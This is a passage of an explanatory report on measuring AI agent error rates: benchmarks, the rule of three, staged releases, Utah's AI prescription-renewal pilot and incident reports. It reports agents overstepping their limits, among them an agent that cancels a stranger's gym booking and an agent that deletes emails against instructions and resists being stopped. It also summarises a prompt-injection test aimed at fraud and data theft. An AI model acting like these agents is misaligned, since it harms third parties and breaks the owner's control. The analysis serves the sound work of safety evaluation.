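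The same model can also score very differently at different settings. GPT-6 Sol passed 30 per cent of EverydayBench at its lowest effort setting and 45 per cent at its highest. More effort generally costs the maker more, so a customer should ask which setting produced the advertised figure and which one the subscription includes.

Other decisions are easier to miss:

- EverydayBench discards any attempt that times out or crashes and repeats it until one run finishes cleanly. That is reasonable for comparing models, but an owner whose assistant crashes halfway through a booking can't discard the attempt.
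- The answers in the fixed set got worse with age. Their average score fell from 69 per cent to 63 after 20 days and 61 after 30, because prices and availability on the cited pages had changed. A recommendation that was right on Monday may be wrong when the assistant acts on it.
- In the Princeton study, the safety judge's scale labels a score of 6 to 8 out of 10 as "high" severity and gives exposure of personal data as an example. The researchers then convert such scores to a weight of 0.5, half as much as the most serious violations.

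Someone has to make these choices, and none of them is dishonest, but they mean that two scores are comparable only if the same people produced them in the same way. A difference of a few points between the scores on two makers' websites therefore carries almost no information.

### What a score can justify

Benchmarks are most safely used to rule systems out, because an agent that does badly on a test easier than the real job will probably do badly at the job. The best agents fail 45 per cent of EverydayBench. At that rate, unsupervised agents would meet even the loosest limit in the earlier table, one harmful error in 36, only if fewer than about one failure in 16 did harm. That seems unlikely when the task is finding a flat and paying the deposit. Still, it's worth reading a sample of a system's failures before rejecting it. Anyone who had judged an agent by the Princeton group's spreadsheet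 questions would have wrongly blamed it for a missing piece of code.

A high score is weaker evidence that an agent is reliable than a low score is that it isn't. An agent that does harm once in every 100 airline tasks would still have a 27 per cent chance of doing none in all 130 runs (26 tasks, five times each), even if the runs were independent, which they aren't.

Benchmarks are also useful for ranking candidates, provided that all of them did the same tasks, were marked the same way, and ran at the settings a customer would get. Huang and colleagues ran three agents again after 30 days, and the changes were small compared with the gaps between agents. But the ranking depends on the type of task. GPT-5.6 Sol was best at looking things up, Claude Fable 5.1 was best at planning, and GPT-6 Astra shared first place for customised documents and tools, so the overall winner may be the wrong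 choice for someone who only wants help with travel plans.

Finally, scores can help a maker choose what to *pilot* (try with real customers while a person still approves each action). The detailed profile is more useful here than the total. On Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, consistency is 0.84 on one benchmark and 0.61 on the other, which is a good reason to start with tasks like those in the first. Within a benchmark, a maker can pilot only the tasks that an agent got right on every run. The maker can also choose an agent with slightly lower accuracy if it issues far fewer wrong refunds.

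The pilot has to use the same product that was tested. Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim needs measured results for the exact configuration in use, and that anyone who changes a prompt, a tool or the model has to retest the affected parts.

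## Working out how much testing is needed and releasing in stages

A maker that pilots its assistant with a person approving each action has to decide when the pilot has run long enough. Suppose the bill-paying assistant proposes 1,000 payments and careful checkers find nothing wrong with any of them. Its error rate could be zero, but it could also be one in 2,000, because at that rate it would complete 1,000 payments without a mistake about 60 per cent of the time. A short calculation shows how high the rate could plausibly be.

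### The rule of three

If the assistant gets each payment wrong with probability p, and the errors are independent, the chance of n correct payments in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. Statisticians call this result the *rule of three*, and 3 ÷ n is the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate. If the true rate were any higher, a clean run of that length would happen less than one time in 20. So 1,000 clean payments show only that the rate is probably below three in 1,000, and 30,000 are needed to lower that bound to one in 10,000.

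When the test does find errors, a larger number replaces the 3. It is 4.7 after one error, 6.3 after two and 29 after 20. The auditor in the restated claim, who found 20 errors in 20,000 payments, gets an upper bound of 29 in 20,000, or about one in 690. That is within the illustrative limit of one in 540 for a payment to the wrong company.

The other limits in that table call for very different amounts of testing:

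| Stakes | Tolerable error rate (illustrative) | Trials needed with no errors | Trials needed with one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible and cheap | 1 in 36 | 108 | 170 |
| Costly but recoverable | 1 in 540 | 1,620 | 2,560 |
| Irreversible | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 |
| Bodily harm | 1 in 1.8 million | 5.4 million | 8.5 million |

An assistant that only just meets a limit will almost certainly fail the test for it. If its true error rate is one in 10,000, it has a 5 per cent chance of making 30,000 payments without an error. For an 80 per cent chance, it would need a rate of about one in 134,000. If the maker can rerun a failed test, even the assistant at one in 10,000 has about an even chance of a clean result within 14 attempts, so judging a clean result requires knowing how many attempts were made.

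The best-known use of this arithmetic is in *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock's 2016 report for the research organisation RAND. They calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a fatal crash to show that they were at least as safe as American drivers, whose rate was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Three divided by that rate is 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars about 12 and a half years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

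Software companies collect trials much faster than a single household can. Ten thousand households with ten bills a month make 300,000 payments in three months, which would take one household 2,500 years. Grading the payments is harder than collecting them. Checking all 300,000 at one minute each takes 5,000 hours and would cost $150,000 at $30 an hour, which a large company can afford.

The graders also have to be good at spotting errors. If they notice only a share d of them, the bound on the error rate after a run with no detected errors is 3 ÷ (d × n). Graders who catch 90 per cent of errors barely change the number of payments needed, but graders who catch 15 per cent raise it from 300,000 to two million.

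### Repeated scenarios, updates and new users

The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that the system doesn't change, and that the test cases are the kind the system will handle later. Consumer products rarely meet all three conditions.

Because agents tend to pass or fail the same task consistently, ten runs of one bill don't amount to ten independent trials. Statisticians adjust for this with a correlation ρ between attempts at the same scenario, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always agree. With m attempts at each scenario,

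effective number of trials = total attempts ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

Updates cause a different problem because, strictly, the evidence has to be gathered again for each new version of the model. If the maker updates the bill payer every month, each version handles only 100,000 payments across 10,000 households, so the maker can never show that a version's error rate is below about one in 33,000. A maker can reasonably argue that a small change leaves most of the old evidence valid, but it should have to make that argument.

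New users bring new cases. Suppose 1 per cent of bills are handwritten. An error-free test on 30,000 randomly chosen bills includes only about 300 handwritten ones, so the upper bound on the error rate for handwritten bills is 1 per cent, a hundred times looser than the overall bound. If the maker later starts selling to small builders and handwritten bills rise to a fifth of the total, the overall bound no longer holds.

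### No successful attacks in 720 attempts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) cites a prompt injection test to support automatic review of an agent's actions. Anthropic commissioned the test from Trajectory Labs, which wrote 72 attack scenarios, kept them from Anthropic and ran each one ten times against each model. A successful attack would have led to irreversible harm outside the test, such as financial fraud or the theft of sensitive data. Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 each withstood all 720 attempts.

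If the 720 attempts were independent, the upper bound for each model is 3 ÷ 720, or 0.4 per cent. If repeats of a scenario always end the same way, there were only 72 trials, and the bound is about 4 per cent. A correlation of 0.5 between repeats would give 131 effective trials and a bound of 2.3 per cent. The published zeros aren't enough to tell which of these is right, because a scenario that fails ten times out of ten looks the same in all three cases.

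The attacks succeeded in 5.83 per cent of attempts (42 of 720) against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's automatic review switched on, and in 19.03 per cent without it, so they were strong enough to work against at least one model. OpenAI released a newer version of its review before Anthropic published these figures, so the comparison may be out of date.

For the Claude models, however, the test shows little about how much automatic review helps. Without additional safeguards, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09 per cent. If that average covers the same three models, it represents about two successes in 2,160 attempts, and the drop from two to none with automatic review could easily be luck.

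The 4 per cent bound applies only to attacks like those tested. Trajectory Labs tuned them against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that isn't in the published results, whereas criminals can practise on the current product and drop whatever doesn't work. Attackers adapt to defences, so there is no fixed success rate for a test to measure. Once an attacker finds a method that works, they can use it on a million households. A test in which no attack succeeds is good evidence that the product resists known attacks, but the maker needs to keep commissioning new attacks to test it against.

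### Utah lets an AI renew prescriptions

Utah is an example of a staged release where mistakes could injure people. In January 2026 the state announced that an AI made by Doctronic, a telehealth company, would renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. Utah was the first US state to approve this, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026).

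A patient proves their identity and photographs an old label or pill bottle. The system compares it with a national record of dispensed drugs, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent health changes. It either approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician. It can't start a new drug or change a dose. Each renewal costs $4, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

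Doctronic's main evidence of accuracy came from a different task. The signed contract, published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), includes the company's proposal, which cites a study of 500 urgent-care video consultations. Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study. The AI and the clinician gave the same leading diagnosis in 81 per cent of cases, and their treatment plans "aligned" in 99.2 per cent. Experts reviewed the cases where the diagnoses differed and judged the AI's performance better in 36.1 per cent of them.

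The second figure was the persuasive one. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the data impressed Utah's Department of Commerce. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that critics pointed out that the finding had not been peer reviewed. A larger problem is that urgent care mostly involves new complaints, while a renewal depends on whether a drug that someone has taken for years is still right for them. The 99.2 per cent figure also needs a definition of "aligned". The AI and the clinician disagreed about the leading diagnosis in roughly 95 cases but about the treatment in only four. Either many urgent-care complaints get the same treatment whatever the diagnosis, or "aligned" is a loose standard.

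The contract lists 192 drugs, from vitamins and ibuprofen to antidepressants and blood thinners. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), written in May, says the list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is looser than it sounds, because the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug for which the memo says kidney tests are relevant.

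The memo also proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and adding checks for several other drugs. For example, the AI should ask about signs of bleeding before renewing certain blood thinners, and send any patient who reports one to a physician. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, later reported that one drug had been removed, probably flecainide.

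The contract sets out three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each of the AI's decisions before anything goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a physician reviews each decision afterwards. After that, physicians review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals every month.

Press accounts describe the phases differently. Becker's Hospital Review, citing Politico, says physicians check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. The contract lists nine classes, so that would make 2,250 prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in phase two the company will check only 10 per cent of cases. If that means 100 of the 1,000 patients, finding no bad renewals among them would only put an upper limit of 3 per cent on the rate of bad renewals.

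Seven months after its launch, the pilot was still in phase one, according to Fierce Healthcare. On 9 October, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) listed it alongside newer pilots from Legion, Nolla and August AI. The contract's first 12 months ended on 24 October 2026, and it allows one extension of up to 12 more months.

### What the first five months showed

In May the state published results for the first five months. Of every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended renewal for 720 and sent 280 to a physician, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the recommendations (about 655 of the 720) and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before deciding the other 65. They judged 69 per cent of the escalations appropriate and the rest overcautious. Such caution mostly makes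 patients wait longer, and the state's AI office said it was in no hurry to reduce it.

Fierce Healthcare also reports that at least one of two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97 per cent of all recommended renewals. The second physician reviewed the cases in which the first had wanted more information, but apparently nobody rechecked the 91 per cent that the first had accepted. This way of counting is lenient, because the second review could only raise the figure. To get a fair figure, the second physician would have to review a random sample of the accepted renewals too.

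Neither article gives the number of cases, and Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If the AI recommended 100 renewals, 91 per cent agreement is compatible with a true rate of about 84 to 95 per cent. If it recommended 10,000, the range is only 90 to 92. The contract ends phase one at 250 patients, and the pilot was still in that phase, so the actual number may well have been closer to 100 than to 10,000.

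Agreement also doesn't measure safety. A physician who wants a blood test first isn't predicting harm, so the 9 per cent is not an error rate. But the reviewers judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, the physician would probably not know about it either and might approve the same bad renewal. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, though the state has since started an independent evaluation.

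The state did look at how much the disagreements mattered. At about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the disagreements from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". These results are encouraging for a cautious start, but the severity ratings are the company's own, for cases that a physician had already caught.

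### What 250 or 1,250 patients can prove

If none of the 250 patients in phase one is harmed, the upper bound on the rate of harm is 3 ÷ 250, or 1.2 per cent. If no one is harmed in phase two either, the bound for all 1,250 patients is 0.24 per cent, or about one in 420. At that rate, 240 of 100,000 patients with one renewal each could come to harm.

The bound after both phases is more than 4,000 times the illustrative limit of one in 1.8 million for a fatal error. A less serious harm is a fairer test for a small pilot. If a bad renewal leads to a hospital visit that costs $10,000, and a review still costs $5 and catches 90 per cent of bad renewals, the limit is one in 1,800. Showing that the error rate is below that limit would take 5,400 renewals with no errors, about four times as many as the two phases contain if each patient renews one prescription.

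Phase one can't even establish the 1.2 per cent bound for the AI alone, because the physicians may have stopped dangerous renewals that the AI approved. The relevant number in this phase is how many renewals the AI approved that an independent expert would call dangerous. The rule of three applies to the AI only if that number is zero.

The evidence is also split by drug. With 250 patients and 192 drugs, the average drug gets one or two patients, and some will get none. Common drugs such as blood pressure pills will supply most of the cases, while blood thinners may pose the greater danger. If patients renew several prescriptions, as Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle says many do, there will be more renewals to check, but renewals for the same patient are not fully independent.

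Phase three would catch a common fault but could easily miss a rare one. Suppose the AI issues 10,000 renewals a month and ten of them are dangerous. A random 5 per cent sample has a 40 per cent chance of including any of the ten. Under the contract, physicians also analyse escalated cases every quarter, but those cases wouldn't include a dangerous renewal that the AI approved with confidence.

Doctronic's plans would make some of this evidence out of date. Its other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, and Pavelle hopes to add drugs such as GLP-1s, the class that includes Ozempic. Making the system less cautious would change the part that matters most, so the result would be a new version, and results for blood pressure pills are weak evidence about GLP-1s. Oskowitz has also called the AI "infinitely safer than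 a human doctor", according to Becker's Hospital Review. No pilot could show that, and one with 250 patients couldn't show that the AI was even twice as safe unless doctors harmed more than 2 per cent of the patients whose prescriptions they renewed.

### The objections and the state's reply

Utah's medical licensing board learned about the agreement only after the system was live. In April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking for an immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgment, because a patient who keeps refilling without one may stay on an outdated treatment for years.

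The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) pointed out that a physician still approved every renewal, that Doctronic reports monthly and that the state can cancel the pilot at any time. The pilot also has to show "consistent safety" in each phase before the next begins. The department said several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before the launch, and it invited the board to examine the data. Fierce Healthcare reports that the two sides have since set up a joint working group.

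This is a good reply for phase one. Because a physician approves each renewal, the pilot adds little risk beyond that of ordinary telehealth, and it produces evidence that nobody could get another way. The reply is much weaker for phases two and three. The contract lists what Doctronic must measure, including the approval rate, agreement with physicians and, later, patient satisfaction, but sets no pass mark for any of them. "Consistent safety" could mean 85 or 99 per cent agreement, and the state can decide which after seeing the results.

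The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine physicians and students, objected to that later step. In June it wrote that agreement rates alone don't show that the tool is safe to use independently. It asked the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows that they are safe, including evidence on whether the AI misses clinically important problems. It also warned that physicians may trust the AI's recommendations too much, which would raise the agreement rate without making anyone safer.

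Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, asked who pays for an injury. She also warned of "scope creep", in which a company makes large changes to a tool that has already won approval, TechTarget reports. According to a Stanford summary of *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a JAMA Health Forum opinion on the pilot, the program launched with limited evidence and no plan for an independent evaluation. The summary also notes that physicians use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for check-ups, and automatic renewal may remove that chance.

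The state has met some of these objections. It published the early results and started an independent evaluation. In a May memo, it proposed striking out the terms in which Doctronic denied liability for malpractice and limited most damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The state's later slides list updated terms among the improvements. In the May memo, the state also conceded that the safety of AI renewals in real use "currently cannot be characterized with confidence", partly because people who choose to try the service may differ from other patients.

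The strongest argument for the pilot is that running out of medicine also harms people. The memo cites an estimate that failure to take medication is associated with about 125,000 American deaths a year. According to the memo, covering clinicians also often approve refills from a queue with little review, and pharmacists in most states can issue emergency refills from the dispensing record alone. For someone who would otherwise go without a blood pressure drug, a renewal is worth far more than the $20 assumed in the earlier table, so a higher error rate would be acceptable. But this argument holds only if the pilot reaches such people. At three months the state had no robust evidence of benefits and had scheduled most of the work of measuring them for the later phases.

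### An eye test with pass marks set in advance

IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and, without a physician's approval, either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months. No clinician has to interpret the image. In April 2018 it became the first AI of this kind that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised. In Utah, by contrast, the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

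The company that made IDx-DR set its pass marks before the trial. The system had to detect at least 85 per cent of patients with more than mild disease and clear at least 82.5 per cent of the others. The company then froze the software and enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. An independent reading centre graded each patient using better images than the AI had.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff et al., 2018) reports that IDx-DR detected 87.2 per cent of patients with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of those without it. Only 198 of the 819 patients analysed had the disease, so the detection rate is fairly uncertain. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 81.8 to 91.2 per cent, which includes values below the pass mark.

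The test missed about one diseased patient in eight. That may be acceptable because the disease usually develops slowly, the patient should have another test within a year, and many people with diabetes otherwise get no eye examination. The same error rate would be alarming in a product that pays bills. A trial of 900 patients was large enough to measure an error rate this high, but it could not have shown that a rate was as low as one in 100,000.

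Later research supports the argument about access. Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to either an AI eye examination at their regular clinic or a referral to an eye specialist. Within six months, everyone in the first group had completed an examination, compared with 22 per cent of the second. The trial didn't measure how much disease the AI misses in ordinary use, so the evidence on harmful errors still comes mainly from studies like the original one.

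Doctronic's pilot could use most of this design. Before looking at any more results, the state could set a maximum number of dangerous renewals. It could also freeze the software during each phase and give independent physicians each patient's full medical record as well as the AI's notes. Judging renewals would be harder than reading photographs, because experts disagree more about what makes a renewal dangerous. Agreeing on a definition in advance would still be better than choosing one after the results are in.

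### Planning the stages of a release

A maker can plan the release of a household assistant in the same way, starting from the tolerable error rate. Suppose the bill payer's maker wants to drop approval for payments that could lose about $300, where the tolerable rate is one harmful error in 540 payments. It keeps the approval step while an auditor carefully checks 5,000 randomly chosen payments the assistant proposed. If the auditor finds four harmful errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 9.15 ÷ 5,000, or one in 546, and the assistant just passes. With five, it fails and the approval step stays. The maker has to publish the maximum of four errors before the test begins.

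In the next stage the assistant makes these payments alone, but only for a limited group of households, and the auditor checks every payment afterwards. If this stage also covers 5,000 payments and the true rate is as high as the bound, the maker can expect about nine bad payments, which would cost around $2,700. It can refund that money, so it is reasonable to move through the stages quickly for household bills. A refund can't undo a stroke, so Doctronic needs far more evidence before the first renewal that no physician has approved.

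Later stages can add households, raise spending limits, and replace full checks with random samples. Each new kind of payment needs its own count, since paying 5,000 utility bills without error proves little about tax payments. The samples should include more of the rare and expensive cases than a random draw would, because otherwise nearly all the checking goes to payments that could do little damage.

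The maker also has to be willing to go back a stage, returning the assistant to a short period of approvals or full checks after an update or after a run of errors that would have failed the original test. This is easier to promise before the release than to do afterwards, when millions of customers are used to the assistant acting without asking them.

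## Estimating error rates from incidents and audits in the field

After a release, a maker can keep sampling its assistant's payments because it has the records. Journalists, regulators and customers usually lack those records and hear about errors one at a time, when somebody complains about an emptied inbox or a fee they never agreed to. These complaints are often the only public evidence of how a product behaves in ordinary use, but estimating an error rate from them also requires knowing how many actions the product took and what share of its errors were reported.

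### From reports to a field rate

A list of incidents contains only the errors that somebody noticed and reported. To get from the list to the field rate, an outsider has to know what share of errors people report and how much they use the product:

field rate = reports ÷ (share of errors reported × exposure).

Suppose an assistant has taken a billion actions and people have reported 500 harmful errors. Nobody knows what share of harmful errors people report, but it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 10 per cent.

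| Share of errors reported | Harmful errors | Field rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,000 | 5 in a million (1 in 200,000) |
| 1% | 50,000 | 5 in 100,000 (1 in 20,000) |
| 0.1% | 500,000 | 5 in 10,000 (1 in 2,000) |

The highest rate is a hundred times the lowest, and the other uncertainties are small by comparison. Chance would rarely change the number of reports by more than about 9 per cent in either direction, and if half the reports were duplicates, the rate would only halve. Waiting for more reports, even 50,000 from 100 billion actions, would leave the same hundredfold range.

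Even a range this wide is enough to answer some questions. All three rates are well below the illustrative limit of one in 540 for a payment to the wrong company, and the assistant would exceed that limit only if people reported fewer than one error in 3,700. But for a non-refundable $30,000 fee, the limit is one in 100,000, and the assistant meets it only if people report at least one error in 20.

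Calculating the error rate also requires the exposure, which here is the total number of actions the product has taken. Makers know this number but seldom publish it. An outsider who guesses a billion actions when the true number is 100 million will underestimate the error rate tenfold.

Errors can go unreported for ordinary reasons. Many owners never notice them. EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by public broadcasters, cites a survey in which just over a third of British adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately. People with that much trust have little reason to check. Other owners notice an error but blame themselves, or complain only to their bank. A victim who isn't the owner may not know that an AI was involved.

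People are also more likely to report some errors than others. Suppose an assistant makes 100,000 small errors and 1,000 large ones, and people report one small error in 10,000 and one large error in ten. The reports then cover 10 small errors and 100 large ones, so large errors make up 91 per cent of reported errors but only 1 per cent of all errors. Anyone relying on the reports would think errors were much rarer, and typically much worse, than they are.

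The share of errors that get reported can also change over time. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) covered the agent that hacked an Australian gym's booking system alongside a series of more serious disclosures. Some of that summer's best-known cases involved laboratory agents that reached outside systems during tests, which involve no consumer exposure. After a month of such stories, users are more likely to complain and editors are more likely to publish, so reports can rise even if errors don't.

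### What the incident databases collect

The AI Incident Database groups reports of the same event under one numbered entry, which describes what happened and names the alleged developer, the deployer and those harmed. *Incident 1674*, for example, concerns an assistant that sent an email without approval in August 2026. The database numbers incidents involving all kinds of AI in one series, so 1674 isn't a count of errors by consumer assistants. The entry also can't show how many emails the assistant sent correctly.

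The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that follows news coverage and labels each event an incident or a hazard. Its entry on the gym case, *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026), has an AI-generated summary and warns that the monitor's information should not be treated as the OECD's official view. The entry bases its label partly on the grounds that such misuse "can indirectly harm" other users. That is a sensible test for a list of risks, but a field rate requires a count of people who were actually harmed.

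The gym case also shows how one event can look like several. ABC News, Axios, Engadget, The Indian Express and an Australian government agency all described it. The OECD blames Claude, the model, in its title, while Engadget blames OpenClaw, the software that gave the model its tools. Someone counting headlines by product would count the same cancelled reservation under both names. Grouping reports by event fixes this, but it can make many errors look like one. If a faulty update made 10,000 households pay the wrong company, a database might well record it as one incident.

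Statisticians can sometimes use the overlap between two lists of incidents to estimate how many incidents both lists missed. Suppose one list has 200 incidents, another has 100, and 20 appear on both. The first list contains a fifth of the incidents on the second. If it also contains a fifth of all incidents, there must be about 1,000 in total. This works only if being on one list makes an incident no more or less likely to be on the other. Two lists that both depend on press coverage will tend to contain the same striking incidents, so they overlap too much and the estimated total is too low.

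### What the best-known consumer cases show

In the gym case, a man named Andrew asked his agent to book classes, and it found a flaw that let it book months beyond the normal limit. He then asked it to move him up a waiting list. The booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and the agent tested this by cancelling the reservation of the person in first place, which moved Andrew from fourth to third. Willison (2026) quotes the agent's message and identifies the model as Claude Opus 4.6. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* says the agent couldn't undo the change when Andrew asked it to. The agent was pursuing a legitimate goal, but Australia's cyber-security agency, ASD (2026), noted that Andrew had not explicitly approved the removal.

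An agent can also break an explicit instruction. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a safety director at Meta, watched OpenClaw delete emails from her inbox. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it. The agent later said it had violated her instructions and had saved a rule to get explicit approval first. Its reply is weak evidence of a fix, because the new rule was another instruction and the agent had just ignored one. Her difficulty stopping it matters as much as the deletion, because an owner who relies on being able to intervene needs a stop button that works wherever they are.

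The $30,000 speaking slot in Davos is a different kind of failure, because the agent did what its user asked but at a price he couldn't afford. Andrew Lee, whose company made the agent, told CBS News that agents are "fundamentally hard to trust" and that he likes to control where his own money goes.

Two complaints about Instinct, a personal assistant with a small group of early users, concern permissions. Katie Jacobs Stanton, who founded the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, reported that it had sent an email from her account without checking with her. The email was innocuous, which makes this closer to a near miss than a harmful error, but she disconnected the assistant from her email. Claire Vo, who founded an AI product, disconnected Instinct from her Google account and found three hours later that it could still summarise her messages. According to the AI Incident Database, the assistant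 had kept copies, and nobody has confirmed that it still had access to the account. Instinct's operator later said it had made changes to prevent some actions, so even a perfect count of past errors would have described an older version.

In October 2026 Axios reported that large American banks had found "unauthorised" agents in customers' accounts. The word can mean that the bank hadn't approved the agent or that the customer hadn't approved what it did. An Axios reporter said in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* that the agents were largely following their owners' instructions without the bank's permission. A count of unauthorised agents would therefore consist mostly of agents that did what their owners wanted. Axios also found signs of actions that customers hadn't authorised, such as an agent that called a bank to complain without consulting the account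 holder. Engadget's *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* points out that these claims rest on unnamed sources, and Mint's *US banks allegedly detect unauthorised AI agents accessing customer accounts* notes that the report doesn't establish any financial losses.

The banks' own numbers are also unclear. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* reports that the brokerage Charles Schwab was blocking attempts by major agents in the "tens and twenties" each week. Engadget reports that JPMorgan's chief executive warned of possibly thousands of rogue agents across financial platforms, while Morgan Stanley said it had not observed any on its own platforms. These statements may all be true, since a firm can count only the agents it recognises.

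A well-documented case proves that a failure is possible, and it can disprove a claim that an agent *never* acts without approval. Cases also help makers design tests. A maker that has read about the gym case can check whether its own agent will cancel a stranger's booking to get its owner a place. But the case doesn't show how often agents do this, because it would look the same if they did it once in a thousand bookings or once in a hundred million.

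### What usage studies can and cannot count

Two companies have published large studies of how people use their agents. Both provide some information about exposure.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 randomly chosen *tool calls*, the actions in which a model runs code, looks something up or sends a message. The calls came from businesses and developers that build their own products on Anthropic's models. Claude itself classified 80 per cent of the calls as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, 73 per cent as having a person involved in some way, and 0.8 per cent as irreversible.

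If 0.8 per cent of actions are irreversible, a billion actions would include eight million irreversible ones. Small classification errors could also distort this percentage. If Claude wrongly labelled one reversible action in 200 as irreversible, those errors would make up more than half of the 0.8 per cent. The headline figures also don't show how many irreversible actions had no person involved, which matters most for an unsupervised product. Anthropic says that Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so the true share of supervised calls may be below 73 per cent.

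Anthropic reports that it had no reliable way to link separate calls into sessions, so it couldn't tell whether a task ended well. It also couldn't distinguish real actions from simulated ones, and it believes that many of the riskiest calls were security tests. A customer may have had a person review the results later, which Anthropic couldn't see. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and agents that make many calls per task are overrepresented. The study therefore provides little evidence about households, and it doesn't report an error rate.

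The study's data on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, come somewhat closer to an error rate. New users interrupted Claude in 5 per cent of turns (a turn is one stretch of uninterrupted work) and experienced users in about 9 per cent. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people most often stepped in to provide missing technical context or corrections, which accounted for 32 per cent. Multiplying these figures suggests that people interrupted for this reason in roughly 2 to 3 per cent of turns. This isn't a rate of harmful errors, because some of the missing context was probably the user's omission, many of the mistakes would have been easy to fix, and the figure excludes mistakes that nobody noticed in time.

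The best data on consumers come from Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent that Perplexity launched in July 2025. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) covers Comet's use up to 22 October 2025. Five of the six authors worked at Perplexity. The paper counts a query as "agentic" only if the agent took control of the browser or acted in another application, such as an email account.

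Personal use accounted for 55 per cent of agentic queries. Help with course exercises was the most common single task, at 9 per cent. Shopping for goods also made up 9 per cent and managing accounts 7 per cent, but the shopping figure includes queries from people who only wanted to search for or compare products. Counting purchases would be more useful than counting shopping queries, because a wrong purchase costs money while a bad search usually only wastes time.

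Accounts of the study often mention "hundreds of millions" of interactions, but this number includes ordinary questions as well as agentic queries. If, for illustration, between 1 and 30 per cent of 300 million queries were agentic, the agent would have handled between 3 million and 90 million. Dividing the number of known Comet incidents by 300 million would then give an error rate about 3 to 100 times too low.

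The researchers' exclusions are reasonable for a study of what people do with agents, but they would bias a study of errors. The researchers left out users who had deleted their accounts, some of whom may have left because something went wrong. They also left out queries that triggered more than one call to the browser or another application. They say such queries were rare, but a longer chain of actions gives an agent more chances to fail.

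The study allows a rough check on who reports incidents. People in digital technology, finance, management and entrepreneurship made up about 45 per cent of those who used Comet's agent. Andrew works for a company that sells AI products, according to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, and Yue, Stanton, Vo and the user in the Davos case all work in technology or invest in it. If incidents and reports were spread evenly across users like Comet's, the chance that all five complainants came from these groups would be about 2 per cent. OpenClaw and Instinct probably attract a more technical crowd than Comet does, which would explain some of this. Still, it seems likely that people with a large following and press contacts are much better at getting their incidents noticed.

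Other usage studies have the same main gap. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) uses automatic classifiers to study Codex, OpenAI's coding and work agent, and *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) uses more recent data from Perplexity. Both are mainly about adoption and the kind of work people delegate. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) examined 177,000 tools made for agents and found that evidence is still limited on which environments agents can reach and how far those environments restrict them.

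### Audits that sample live answers

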